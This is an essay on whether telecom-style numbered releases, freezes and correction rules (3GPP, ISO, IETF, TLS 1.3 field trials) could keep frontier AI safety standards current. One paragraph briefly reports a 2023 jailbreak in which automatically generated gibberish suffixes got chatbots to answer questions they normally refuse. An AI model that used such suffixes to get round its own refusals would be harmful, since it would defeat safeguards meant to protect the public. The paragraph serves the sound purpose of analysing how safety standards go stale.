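# Versioned release cycles as a model for keeping AI safety standards current

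## How standards are issued in versions, and how AI safety standards go out of date

A versioned release cycle is a way of keeping a technical specification current. The organisation in charge gathers proposals for change, freezes the content on a set date and publishes it under a version number. After that, it corrects errors in the published version and saves everything new for the next one. Mobile network specifications are issued this way. Since about 2023, AI companies, governments and standards bodies have been writing specifications for testing the most capable AI models and limiting the harm they can do, and these go out of date fast. Whether the telecom method would suit them depends partly on what exactly goes out of date and partly on who can require anyone to follow a new version.

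### What a standard is, and who makes it count

The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, part of its World Development Report 2025, defines standards as "codified solutions meant for common and repeated use" that several parties recognise. This excludes a company's internal rules, such as a fast-food chain's set size for hamburger buns, even if they are written down and used every day.

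The same chapter sorts standards by what they do. Measurement standards define how to measure something. Compatibility standards let separately made things work together, as a common rail gauge does. Quality standards set a level that a product or process has to reach. Most telecom and internet specifications are compatibility standards. An AI safety standard is mostly a combination of measurement and quality standards, because it defines how to test what a model can do and sets a level at which somebody has to act.

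A standards body writes and maintains technical specifications by an agreed procedure. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), founded in 1865, is intergovernmental. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, founded in 1947) is a federation of national standards bodies, and so is the older International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1906). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 1986), which writes the core protocols of the internet, lets anyone take part. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* counts 20,953 standards developed by ISO and 7,661 by the IETF. Standards for mobile networks come from 3GPP, a partnership of regional telecom organisations.

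These bodies reach agreement differently, and that affects their speed. At ISO, experts first agree on a draft among themselves and then countries vote on it. The IETF settles for "rough consensus" and wants "running code", meaning that somebody has built the thing and it works. The World Bank judges ISO's double layer of consensus slower and more expensive, but also more representative and more likely to produce standards that last. (The IETF's openness has limits in practice: 80 percent of its participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America.)

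A standard is voluntary until a law cites it, a buyer writes it into a contract, or a gatekeeper, such as a web browser maker, shuts out products that do not meet it. The ITU's radio recommendations, for example, are generally voluntary but become binding when the international Radio Regulations incorporate them. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, encourages governments to use standards in both law and procurement, but says that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement and cannot extend the law.

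Writing a standard, testing against it and enforcing it are separate jobs, usually done by different people. For example, ISO and IEC committees wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how a company should manage its AI work. Independent auditors can check whether a company follows it, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the auditors' competence. If the company fails, its customers or a regulator decide the consequences. *Repurposing the Wheel*, a workshop report on lessons for AI standards (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), uses the usual term for this checking, "conformity assessment", which covers testing, inspection, auditing and certification.

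Engineers also distinguish two kinds of test for products that have to exchange signals. A conformance test checks one product against the specification. For example, a laboratory might connect a phone to equipment that simulates a network and check whether the phone responds as the specification requires. An interoperability test checks whether independently built products, such as one company's phone and another's base station, work together. Both products can pass their conformance tests and still fail to connect, because two teams of engineers can interpret an ambiguous sentence in the specification differently.

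### Three ways to keep a standard current

Standards bodies update their documents by one of three methods, or some mixture of them:

- Periodic revision. The body leaves a standard alone for some years, then reviews it and decides whether to confirm, change or withdraw it. ISO works this way.
- Numbered releases. The body publishes a whole set of specifications together, with the content fixed at a date. 3GPP's Release 15, which contained the first full set of 5G specifications, is an example; engineers call the point at which the content closes the freeze.
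- Continuous editing. Editors change the text whenever a change is ready, and there are no numbered editions. HTML, the language of web pages, is a "living standard" of this kind.

ISO standards have come up for systematic review every five years, but ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its members and committees that "stability dates" will replace that review from May 2027. A stability date marks the end of the period in which users can expect a document to stay as it is. The committee in charge picks the date within limits that ISO/IEC (2026) set in the new edition of their joint procedural rules, which allow at most five years for a first edition and up to twelve more each time the committee confirms the text. The date therefore caps how long a standard can go unexamined, but the committee may still open a revision whenever it wants.

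The committee cannot issue an update as a correction. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a correction fixes an accidental error or ambiguity in the text that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use. The rules expressly exclude information that was right at publication but has since gone out of date. To change that, the committee has to start an amendment or a revision, which is a new project with its own drafts and ballots. This is awkward for a safety standard, which can become unsafe to rely on even if everything in it was correct when published. To get around this, a committee can ask for a maintenance agency to look after a document that needs frequent modification, or keep the standard as a database under separate ISO and IEC procedures.

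### How long a new standard takes

According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the traditional process for developing standards often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication and cannot keep pace with AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The figure comes from a June 2025 paper by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

ISO's own planning documents give nearly the same numbers, but count from a later starting point. ISO (2020), a handbook for the people who run its committees, lists development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. The committee has 8 months on the fastest track and 24 on the slowest to produce the draft that goes to all national bodies. The rest of the time is for translation, voting, comments and publication. An ISO planning chart shows that the tracks begin only after members have approved the proposal, and the vote on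 a proposal takes 12 weeks by default. Counted from the proposal itself, the tracks take roughly 21, 27 and 39 months, so the ITU's range is a little short.

Planned schedules for standards can also slip. In November 2023, a committee registered a 24-month project to revise ISO 7372, an existing directory of data elements for trade documents. The project leader soon thought 24 months was too short. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) extended the project to 36 months, with publication due in November 2026. One case proves little about the average, but this was a revision of a mature document in a field that changes much more slowly than AI.

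The rules that took effect in October 2026 replace the separate tracks with one deadline. ISO/IEC now automatically cancel a project if it has not reached the approval stage, where the final vote takes place, within 36 months. An international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Because publication follows the vote, a standard that uses all this time will come out more than four years after it was proposed. The limit also excludes time that laboratories spend comparing test results with one another. This exclusion is sensible, but it could add a lot of time for a standard about testing AI models.

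A committee can publish sooner than the usual 18 to 36 months if it accepts less than full international consensus. Where the market has an urgent need, it may issue a Publicly Available Specification, which requires only a simple majority in a single eight-week ballot. The specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse.

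The ICC concedes that standards-setting is often slow compared with AI, but argues that it can respond faster than regulation and that regular review keeps standards relevant. The comparison with regulation has some support. Speakers on US workplace safety told Narayanan and colleagues that making a rule there can take 10 to 12 years. But a standard written faster than a regulation can still be out of date when it is issued if the models change several times while the committee is drafting it.

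### Frontier AI and the documents meant to keep it safe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The worry is that some of their abilities could cause severe harm to the public, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Developers therefore run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They also use safeguards, which are measures to prevent or limit harm, such as filtering the model's answers, restricting who gets access, and securing the model's files.

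A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Its central element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. For example, a developer might promise that once tests show a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until certain filters and security controls are in place. Governments and companies endorsed this approach in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

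One company's safety framework covers only that company, so it is not really a standard by the World Bank's definition. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. They found that the frameworks are agile and specific to frontier AI, but often do not explain why a threshold sits where it does or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards have a mature structure for those questions, but they are often abstract, their writers did not have frontier AI in mind, and standards bodies do not update them fast enough to keep up with the technology.

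### Four ways to go stale

"Out of date" covers several different failures, and they call for different repairs.

A test saturates when the best models all score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects published in 2020, saturated within about four years. MMLU measures general knowledge, but tests for dangerous skills can also saturate, and the loss is worse. A developer who relied on low scores to show that a model was harmless can no longer do so, but high scores on an easy test do not establish that the model is dangerous either, so someone has to write a harder test.

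A threshold can also stop indicating danger accurately even if the test behind it still works. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a new model below the threshold may be able to do what once took a model above it. This makes the missing explanations that Ziosi and colleagues noticed a practical problem, because outsiders will find it hard to show that a threshold is out of date if nobody wrote down what harm it was meant to indicate.

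A standard can also go out of date when someone defeats a safeguard it requires. In 2023 researchers found that adding automatically generated strings of near-gibberish to a question got several leading chatbots to answer when they would normally refuse. A developer of such a chatbot might comply fully with a standard that requires training models to refuse and still have little protection. Of the four failures, this one leaves the least time to respond, because attackers can use the method the day it becomes public. ISO's correction procedure also fits it poorly, because the standard contained no error when the committee published it.

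Finally, a new risk can fall outside a standard's scope. A rule that requires tests before a model's public release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, to write its software or do its research. Even if the standard's tests, thresholds and safeguards are adequate, they do not apply to that model. To fix this, a committee has to widen the scope, and under the ISO/IEC rules such a revision needs a two-thirds majority.

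One response is to write standards in more general terms, so that less of the text goes out of date. Narayanan and colleagues warned in 2023 that a standard tied to one AI architecture may not be useful for long, and they seem right on that narrow point. But the details most likely to go out of date are also the ones that make a safety standard useful. The risk management standards in the comparison by Ziosi and colleagues have lasted because they are abstract, which is also part of why they give a developer little help in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

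Telecom and internet engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. Their specifications have to be exact down to the bit, and manufacturers need them to stay the same for years, but new attacks and products appear between meetings. Which of their practices kept a specification stable enough to build on and current enough to be useful?

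## Mobile networks: how 3GPP freezes and corrects a release

3GPP adds new functions to its specifications only in numbered releases, which have come out about every year and a half, but it issues corrections to finished releases every three months. A manufacturer can therefore build to a finished release knowing that nobody will add functions to it, and 3GPP can fix a serious mistake without waiting for the next release.

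3GPP has one group for radio, one for services and overall architecture, and one for phones and the core network (the central systems that connect calls and data). Working groups draft the specifications, and each of the three groups approves its own at a quarterly plenary, or full meeting. Lipford (2026) reports in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* that about 400 people attended the radio plenary.

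3GPP's specifications have no legal standing of their own. They become official standards only when 3GPP's regional partners publish them (IEEE ComSoc, *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*, 2026). A procedures document, TR 21.900, sets the rules for writing and changing them. ETSI, the European partner, publishes its edition as *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022). What the Spec's copy of the current text, *3GPP 21.900 v20.0.0*, has the same rule on freezing as the ETSI edition.

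### From requirements to code

A release is a set of specifications from which a complete mobile system can be built. 3GPP writes it in stages and freezes them one after another. Stage 1 describes the service as a user would experience it. Stage 2 describes the architecture, which covers what each part of the network does and what information the parts exchange. Stage 3 defines the protocols, the exact messages the parts send each other.

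For example, Release 20 will let emergency workers' devices relay a signal through other devices when the network is out of reach. Stage 1 sets the requirement that a firefighter in a basement should be able to call for help this way. Stage 2 covers how the devices find each other and relay the call, and stage 3 specifies the format of each message. Lipford reports that by June 2026 the architecture work was complete and the protocol groups were taking over.

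The last step is a separate freeze of the machine-readable code, the parts of a release written in formats that software can process directly. Engineers use ASN.1 for messages between phones and base stations, and OpenAPI for interfaces inside the core network. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* describes the three months between the protocol freeze and the code freeze as a period of extensive review and correction. According to RCR Wireless, a trade publication, manufacturers have enough at the code freeze to start building commercial products that work together.

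*3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the 5G part of Release 20. In June 2026, 3GPP agreed on the timetable for Release 21, which will contain the first 6G specifications.

| Step | What 3GPP fixes | Release 20 (5G) | Release 21 (5G and 6G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Service requirements | June 2025 | March 2027 |
| Stage 2 | Architecture | September 2026 | June 2028 |
| Stage 3 | Protocols | March 2027 | December 2028 |
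| Code | ASN.1 and OpenAPI files | June 2027 | March 2029 |

In both releases, the code freezes 24 months after the requirements. A need noticed during those two years normally has to wait for the next release. An AI standard on this timetable could describe models that developers had already replaced by the time it came out.

The timetable has some slack. At least 80 percent of stage 2 has to be ready at a checkpoint three months before the stage freezes. 3GPP will approve the package of work for Release 21 in March 2027, but an analyst quoted by IEEE ComSoc points out that several of the radio groups will not settle their part until three months later. The table also leaves out the studies that come before stage 1. 3GPP began its first work on 6G in 2024, about five years before the code freeze.

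### What can change after a freeze

Once a plenary has approved a specification, the only way to alter its technical content is a change request, which any member organisation can write. 3GPP's *Change Requests* describes the procedure. A cover sheet explains why the specification needs the change, and the affected pages follow with every edit marked. The working group in charge may ask for several revisions before it agrees. The plenary then makes the final decision. Each request covers only one topic because the plenary should accept or reject it whole.

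Every request also has a letter that identifies the kind of change it makes. If its author cannot say which letter applies, the rules require the request to be rejected automatically.

| Category | Kind of change | In a frozen release |
|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats, in a later release, a change to an earlier one | Allowed if the original change is |
| B | Adds or deletes a feature | Barred, except to bring the release's specifications into line |
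| C | Changes how a feature works | Barred, with the same exception |
| D | Improves wording or layout only | Barred |
| F | Corrects an error | Only if the correction is essential |

(Category E is not in use.)

Engineers call the test for an essential correction FASMO, for "frequent and serious misoperation". A request passes only if it addresses a case that comes up often and goes wrong because of an error or a significant ambiguity in the text. The only other corrections allowed in a frozen release repair mistakes made when inserting an earlier change. Clumsy sentences and errors that almost never cause trouble stay in the text.

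The test is strict because a correction can itself cause problems. If a phone maker has built to the old text and a network operator has updated to the new one, their products may no longer work together. This was a concern when operators were preparing the first 5G networks. In 3GPP's *Interoperability and compatibility of 5G specifications*, the chairs of the radio groups responded to industry questions about which corrections were backward compatible, meaning that equipment built before the correction would still work with equipment built after it.

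The rules fit a new attack less well. If somebody finds a way to break the protection a specification describes, but the text contains no error, a new defence would probably count as new functionality. On a strict reading, it then belongs in category B or C and has to wait. ISO's definition of a correction leaves much the same gap. A 3GPP plenary may still approve a B or C change to a frozen specification if it reaches consensus that the exception is justified. That requires several hundred people from competing companies to agree, and the rule sets no deadline.

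The ordinary process is enough when a threat is visible years ahead. For example, 3GPP's security group has been studying encryption that should withstand quantum computers, and by June 2026 3GPP had approved work to write it into specifications for future systems.

A frozen specification can later be closed or withdrawn. After a plenary closes a specification, the text remains available, but nobody can correct it, even to match a fix in a newer release. Withdrawal removes a specification from the valid set, usually because it contradicts later ones and would confuse anyone building from it. Before withdrawing a specification, 3GPP has to post a notice on its website asking outsiders for comments and remove references to it from all other specifications. ETSI's edition applies the same procedure to single functions. 3GPP also has to name the withdrawal as an objective of a work item, which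 can be the one that defines the replacement or one set up only to retire the old text.

### One correction in two releases

A 3GPP version number has three parts. In version 18.4.1, the 18 is the release, the 4 means the text has had four technical updates since its approval for that release, and the 1 means it has had one purely editorial update since the last technical one. Numbers beginning with 0, 1 or 2 belong to drafts. A draft becomes version 1.0.0 when the group writing it thinks it is at least 60 percent stable, and 2.0.0 at 80 percent. On approval, the first part changes to the release number, for instance from 2.0.0 to 18.0.0.

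In a hypothetical case, a specification exists as version 17.6.0 in Release 17 and version 18.3.0 in Release 18, both frozen. It requires a phone turned away by a busy network to wait ten seconds before trying again, but does not specify whether the wait starts when the phone sends its request or when the refusal arrives. One manufacturer's phones start counting when they send the request, so they try again too soon and the network turns them away again. At crowded stations, this happens all day.

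An engineer at a member company writes a category F request against version 17.6.0 to specify that the wait begins when the refusal arrives. The cover sheet explains what goes wrong if 3GPP leaves the text unchanged. Release 18 contains the same sentence, so the engineer also writes a category A request, known as a mirror change, against version 18.3.0. The plenary has to decide on the two requests together, since otherwise the fault might be fixed in the older release but remain in the newer one. The plenary approves both, and 3GPP's support team publishes versions 17.7.0 and 18.4.0.

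The engineer may also think five seconds would be a better wait than ten. Shortening the wait is a functional change, so it belongs in category C. The change can go into whichever release is still open, but phones and networks built to Releases 17 and 18 keep the ten-second wait.

The rule also works backwards, so if somebody finds the error while working on Release 18, 3GPP has to fix it in every earlier release that it has not yet closed. This produces many parallel versions of the same specification. In a single batch, TTC, a Japanese standards body that republishes 3GPP's documents, listed the service requirements for 5G as versions 16.18.0, 17.15.0 and 18.18.0. Real updates are also much bigger than the invented example. The change log in What the Spec's *24.501v20.0.0* shows 42 changes to one protocol specification in its December 2025 version.

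### How often releases come out

3GPP's *Releases* lists a functional freeze date and an end date for each release. The detailed protocols should be stable by the end date. The intervals below are the number of calendar months from one functional freeze to the next.

| Release | Functional freeze | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | March 2019 | – |
| 16 | July 2020 | 16 |
| 17 | March 2022 | 20 |
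| 18 | March 2024 | 24 |
| 19 | September 2025 | 18 |
| 20 | March 2027 (planned) | 18 |

The five intervals average a little over 19 months, and none is close to a year. TR 21.900 calls for "approximately annual Releases", and What the Spec's *21.900v20.0.0* shows that the current edition still does. If the protocols for Release 21 freeze in December 2028 as planned, the interval before that freeze will be 21 months.

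These figures measure how often 3GPP publishes a release, not how long each one takes to write. 3GPP works on several releases at once. The requirements for Release 20 froze in June 2025, three months before the functional freeze of Release 19. This overlap lets 3GPP publish about every 19 months, even though each release takes longer than that from the first requirement to the finished code. An AI standards body could copy the overlap to issue new versions more often, but each version's requirements would still be just as old at publication.

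### Two more years of corrections

3GPP keeps correcting a release after its end date, and it tells users of its specifications to expect many more corrections over the following two years or longer. Some of these corrections are hard to avoid, since 3GPP specifies much of its technology before anyone has built it, and engineers find many faults only when they try to build a product from the text.

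What the Spec's *What SA#112 decided* analyses the papers from one plenary, the June 2026 meeting of the services and architecture group. The group had before it 487 change requests for Release 20, which was still open, 143 for Release 19, 36 for Release 18 and 7 for Release 17. More than a quarter therefore concerned releases that 3GPP had already finished. Some of those requests will have been mirrors of one another. Even so, engineers were still finding things they thought worth fixing in Release 17, which had ended four years earlier.

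The same plenary noted that working groups should take care before agreeing to change frozen releases, because networks were already in commercial use. It set no threshold and added no new prohibitions. But the number of change requests falls steeply as a release ages, so a company that starts building two years after the release ends works from a far more settled text than the first companies did.

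A freeze is therefore a weaker promise than the word suggests. 3GPP promises only to leave the list of functions unchanged, not that the text describing them is correct. The text often contains errors, so it needs the quarterly corrections.

### Features that miss the date

3GPP would rather drop a feature from a release than delay the release. Under TR 21.900, its groups should keep to a freeze date as far as possible and move any unfinished work to the next release. 3GPP has done this since its early days, when it renamed most of the planned "Release 2000" as Release 4 and put off the rest until Release 5.

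As an exception to the rule, 3GPP may move the freeze if several important features are late and the release would otherwise come out nearly empty. It can also give one difficult item more time within the same release. For example, 3GPP is working on a function in Release 20 that lets authorised staff listen in remotely on an emergency, such as a hostage-taking. The work turned out to be complicated, and 3GPP extended it to June 2027, when the release's code is due to freeze.

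3GPP allows "early implementation" for companies that can't wait for the next release. This means a manufacturer can put a feature from a newer release into equipment that otherwise follows an older one. 3GPP chooses which features are suitable and publishes extra documentation for them, but does not change the older release.

Moving a feature to the next release does little harm in telecom because features are mostly optional, and a phone without the latest ones still makes calls. 5G-ACIA's *3GPP Releases and Their Implementation*, written for industrial users of 5G, notes that suppliers usually want to see some demand before they build a new feature into their products, so parts of a finished release may take years to reach the market or never get there. But if the drafters of a safety standard ran out of time and postponed a safeguard, developers would not have to use it until the next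 version came out, and somebody might be harmed in the meantime.

### Three deliveries of 5G and one of 6G

3GPP did not keep to a single freeze for Release 15, the first with 5G. In 2017 the industry wanted 5G sooner than the plan allowed, and, as Frumusanu (2017), in *3GPP Completes First 5G NR Specification For Release 15*, reported, 3GPP agreed to split the release and finish the most urgent part first. In the end it came in three parts, or "drops", whose dates Bertenyi (2018), in *RAN adjusts schedule for 2nd wave of 5G specifications*, set out as chair of the radio group:

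- The early drop covered "non-standalone" 5G, in which a phone stays connected to the existing 4G core network and adds a 5G radio link for speed. Its code froze in March 2018.
- The main drop covered standalone 5G, with a core network of its own. Its code froze in September 2018.
- The late drop added further ways of combining 4G and 5G equipment. Its code was due to freeze in June 2019, three months later than first planned.

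The early drop nominally gained six months, and it let operators offer faster data without first replacing their core networks. But Bertenyi wrote in December 2018 that the first commercial networks would use the September version of the specifications, with selected corrections that the radio plenary had approved that week. Those networks therefore did not run on the original March text, and the gain was probably smaller than six months, though manufacturers could at least start designing from the early text.

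Ericsson now call the non-standalone approach a mistake because it held back the more advanced features, which need a 5G core. Ericsson make network equipment and have a stake in how 6G turns out, so they are not neutral. The extra options in the late drop also took up engineers' time, and were delayed because 3GPP gave priority to making the first two drops stable. Few people seem to have missed them. Light Reading reported their release under the headline "Another set of 5G standards was just released, but no one really cares".

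Release 15 also changed the way 3GPP plans. According to Bertenyi, the radio group decided that future releases should leave three months between finishing the physical layer, which is the radio signal itself, and finishing the protocols that run on top of it. To make room, it delayed all of Release 16 by three months. The plans for 6G still include this gap. Qualcomm (2026) gives September 2028 for the physical layer of Release 21 and December 2028 for the protocols.

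Release 21 has one code freeze, in March 2029, and its basic design assumes a standalone 6G network. Qualcomm's *3GPP Release 20* cites a 3GPP document titled "Lean and Streamlined 6G Standards". Whether 3GPP can keep 6G that simple is still in dispute, because operators need a way to move from 5G. In June 2026 the chair of the radio group said "no decisions were possible" on the options for that move. Vodafone had warned that a decision in September would work only if the plenary stopped putting off the choices that affect hardware. There was no agreement in September either, and Muñoz (2026), in *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo*, reported that the question would go to the December meeting in Boston, with European manufacturers and Huawei on opposing sides.

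Many operators want as few options as possible. NGMN, an alliance led by network operators, has been pressing 3GPP to settle on one main route, in which 5G and 6G share the same radio spectrum. TeleSemana's *La 6G entra en la hora de las decisiones* (2026) explains that each additional route can mean new combinations of equipment, more tests and updates, and years of running old and new systems side by side. NGMN repeated its support for spectrum sharing just before the Boston meeting, as C114's *NGMN定调：MRSS是5G向6G演进的首选方案* (2026) reported on 2 December. The dates have not changed so far. 3GPP fixed the timetable in June while a major design question was still open, and Muñoz wrote in October that the industry still expected commercial 6G around 2030.

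An AI standards body under pressure to publish quickly might be tempted by an early drop. Release 15 suggests that this can work if the early part is usable by itself, but that companies will build on whatever comes out first and be slow to leave it.

### Testing phones against the specification

Test specifications come last, and people at 3GPP sometimes call them stage 4. A working group within the radio group writes the conformance tests for phones, and 3GPP freezes a release whether or not the tests are ready.

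Two industry schemes, rather than 3GPP, certify phones: the Global Certification Forum (GCF), which operates worldwide, and PTCRB, which North American operators set up. A manufacturer takes a new phone to a laboratory that the scheme recognises, and the laboratory runs conformance tests that the scheme has selected, mostly from 3GPP's specifications. GCF also requires field trials on live networks, which can catch interoperability faults that the laboratory misses. The law does not generally require certification, but many operators will not accept a phone without it, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow the specification closely.

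The tests can lag far behind. Release 15 ended in June 2019, but ETSI was still publishing new versions of its *User Equipment (UE) conformance specification* (2021), part of the phone test suite for that release, in August 2021, when version 15.11.0 came out. Release 18 ended in June 2024, and Lipford reports that the testing group approved five new pieces of work on conformance tests for the release's emergency-service functions only in 2026. A certification scheme cannot use a test that does not exist yet, so a manufacturer may sell phones with a new function for a year or two before a standard test covers it.

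Telecom can tolerate this delay because when an untested function fails, calls drop or messages go missing, and the operator usually finds out from its own network or its customers. An AI developer may get no such signal when a dangerous capability goes untested. An evaluation standard also consists largely of tests, so a committee that froze one before its tests were ready would have little to publish.

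## The internet and the web: testing a draft in running software

3GPP freezes a specification first and learns from the finished products afterwards, which is one reason it spends years on corrections. By contrast, the engineers who write the internet's protocols often implement a draft, try it on real connections and change the text when something breaks. The IETF's rules don't require this for most documents, but engineers did it on a very large scale for the encryption protocol TLS 1.3 and published many of their measurements. The editors of HTML have gone further and given up numbered editions.

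### Drafts that expire and RFCs that never change

A proposal at the IETF starts as an Internet-Draft, a public working document with no official standing. A draft expires after six months unless someone posts a new version, which restarts the six months. The IETF is rewriting its own rules this way. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) had a version posted in June that would have expired on 25 December. Another version replaced it on 1 July and went out for final comments in the working group, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, which tracks the work.

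When a working group is satisfied with a draft, the group sends it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the IETF's technical work. The IESG then gives the whole IETF time to comment, usually at least two weeks. If the IESG approves the draft, the text comes out as a numbered RFC (short for "Request for Comments", a name left over from 1969).

Once an RFC is published, nobody edits its text. The IETF's *About RFCs* allows one exception, for a copy that displays wrongly, for instance with some of the text cut off. Anyone can report an error, and if reviewers confirm it, they add it to a public list of errata. A substantive change requires a new RFC with a new number, which either updates part of the old one or makes all of it obsolete.

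This is inconvenient for readers, who have to check an RFC's errata and any later RFCs for corrections, whereas version 17.7.0 of a 3GPP specification includes them in the text. But a contract that cites an RFC will always refer to the same words. TLS 1.3 came out in August 2018 as RFC 8446, and the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced that RFC's replacement in July 2026. The protocol is still version 1.3, and the 2018 text is still available for contracts that depend on it.

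### A top level that few documents reach

An RFC can also rise in status as people gain experience with it. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), which Salz and Bradner want to replace, had three maturity levels. A Proposed Standard had been through review but usually didn't need an implementation. To become a Draft Standard, it needed at least two independently written implementations that worked together, and a report documenting this. The top level, Standard, was for specifications in wide and successful use.

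Hardly anything moved up. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, therefore merged the upper two levels into one, called Internet Standard. A specification now qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- At least two independent implementations work together and are in widespread use.
- No known error in the text would make a new implementation fail to work with existing ones.
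- No unused feature makes the specification much harder to build.
- If the technology needs a patent licence, at least two implementers have obtained one separately.

Housley and colleagues dropped the formal interoperability report, on the grounds that widespread use shows the same thing. They also dropped a required yearly review of every document below the top level. Nobody had been doing the reviews, and Housley and colleagues saw no ill effects. A protocol can probably do without scheduled reviews, since its users notice faults. An AI safety standard needs them more, but a review date in its rules won't help much unless somebody is assigned to do the review.

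The top level remained little used after the merger. APNIC's *Running code at IETF* (2021), an article from the organisation that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counted 4,832 RFCs on the standards track in August 2021. Of these, 3,806 were Proposed Standards and only 122, or 2.5 percent, were Internet Standards, the top level. Those 122 RFCs made up 85 standards, because some standards consist of several RFCs. The RFC Editor's *STD Index* (2026) lists 93 standards, and TLS, which most of the web depends on, is not among them.

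The main reason seems to be that nobody gains much from the promotion. Companies build products from Proposed Standards, and their customers rarely ask about the label. To advance a document, someone has to collect the evidence and take the document through another comment period of at least four weeks, even though the protocol already works. As a result, a Proposed Standard can be a protocol that no one has tried or one that billions of people use every day. A standards body for AI could copy the two levels, but they would probably matter only if an outside party, such as a regulator or a large buyer, required the upper one.

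### Running code

The slogan "rough consensus and running code" comes from a talk by David Clark of MIT at an IETF meeting in July 1992, in which he also said, "We reject kings, presidents, and voting." ISO and the IEC had been developing a rival set of network protocols called OSI. APNIC describes their specifications as products of compromise that engineers found difficult or impossible to build into working networks. This account comes from the side whose protocols won out over OSI.

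Rough consensus means that the chair of a working group decides whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, instead of counting votes. At meetings the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal and listen for which hum is louder. Running code means that strangers can build working products from the specification alone, and that those products work together.

The IETF's rules require less than its slogan suggests. Under the June draft by Salz and Bradner, a Proposed Standard still does not usually need an implementation, although the draft calls one highly desirable and lets the IESG require one for changes to the core protocols. Practice varies among working groups. The group for routing between networks commonly asks for reports from implementers before it lets a draft through. In the group for the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses,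 some software makers refused to write any code until the IETF had published the text, because they were unhappy about the number of features that drafts kept adding. If everyone did this, the faults would turn up only after publication, as many of them do at 3GPP.

RFC 7942 (2016) describes a milder way to encourage implementation. Authors can add a section to their draft that lists the known implementations, how much of the draft each one covers and what the programmers learned. They remove the section before publication because such a list quickly goes out of date and an RFC can never change. This is sensible, but readers of the finished RFC can't tell from it whether anyone had implemented the draft.

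### Twenty-eight drafts of TLS 1.3

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. Version 1.3 was begun in 2014 and went through 28 drafts before publication. The editor, Eric Rescorla, posted the last draft in March 2018 as *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018).

Browser makers and website operators tested many of these drafts on the public internet. This was reasonably safe because each draft had its own version number. A TLS connection starts with a "hello" message in which the browser lists the versions it supports, and the server then picks one that it also supports. The finished protocol would get the code 0304. Until then, each draft used a code that began with 7f and ended with the draft number in base 16, so draft 18 was 7f12 (18 is written as 12 in base 16). If a browser offered draft 18 to a server that supported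 only draft 16, the server found no match and used TLS 1.2, and the user noticed nothing. If both drafts had been labeled "TLS 1.3", the browser and server would have agreed to use that version and then failed to communicate.

In October 2016 Chrome's developers proposed a field trial. Benjamin, an engineer at Google, judged the risk of incompatibility low in *Intent to Ship* (2016), since Chrome already worked with other companies' software for draft 16. When the RFC came out in August 2018, Benjamin announced in *Intent to Implement and Ship* (2018) that Chrome would support the final version and remove the drafts. The draft numbers made this cleanup easy, because each draft's number stopped working and so no website could depend on it for long.

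Testing a draft in running software only works if there is something to fall back on. When a client and server did not support the same draft of TLS 1.3, they could use TLS 1.2, which was good enough that the user lost very little.

### What broke

The first serious fault was in servers. In older versions of TLS, the browser's hello message gave only the highest version it supported, written as a pair of numbers. TLS 1.2 was 3.3, and TLS 1.3 was going to be 3.4. A server that didn't support 3.4 was supposed to answer 3.3 and continue. *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, by Sullivan, reports that many servers disconnected instead, and that scans put the failure rate at over 3 percent. No one had noticed because no browser had ever sent a number higher than 3.3. Since draft 16, the browser has written 3.3 in the old field and listed the versions it supports in an extension, an optional part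 of the message that older servers generally ignore.

That fixed most servers, but in February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and far more connections failed than expected. Some people could reach every site with TLS 1.2 but none with TLS 1.3. The cause was middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile operators put in the network to inspect traffic. Draft 18 had removed several fields that no longer served any purpose. Some middlebox makers had seen those fields in every connection for twenty years and built products that blocked anything without them.

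The table gives the failure rate in several trials. The first three rows come from Sullivan, and the last comes from *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017).

| Trial | TLS 1.2 | Draft 18 | Altered draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare | 2.2 | 3.9 | – |
| Chrome to Gmail | 1.7 | 7.7 | – |
| Chrome, later experiment | 1.4 | – | 1.2 |
| Firefox Beta, late 2017 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

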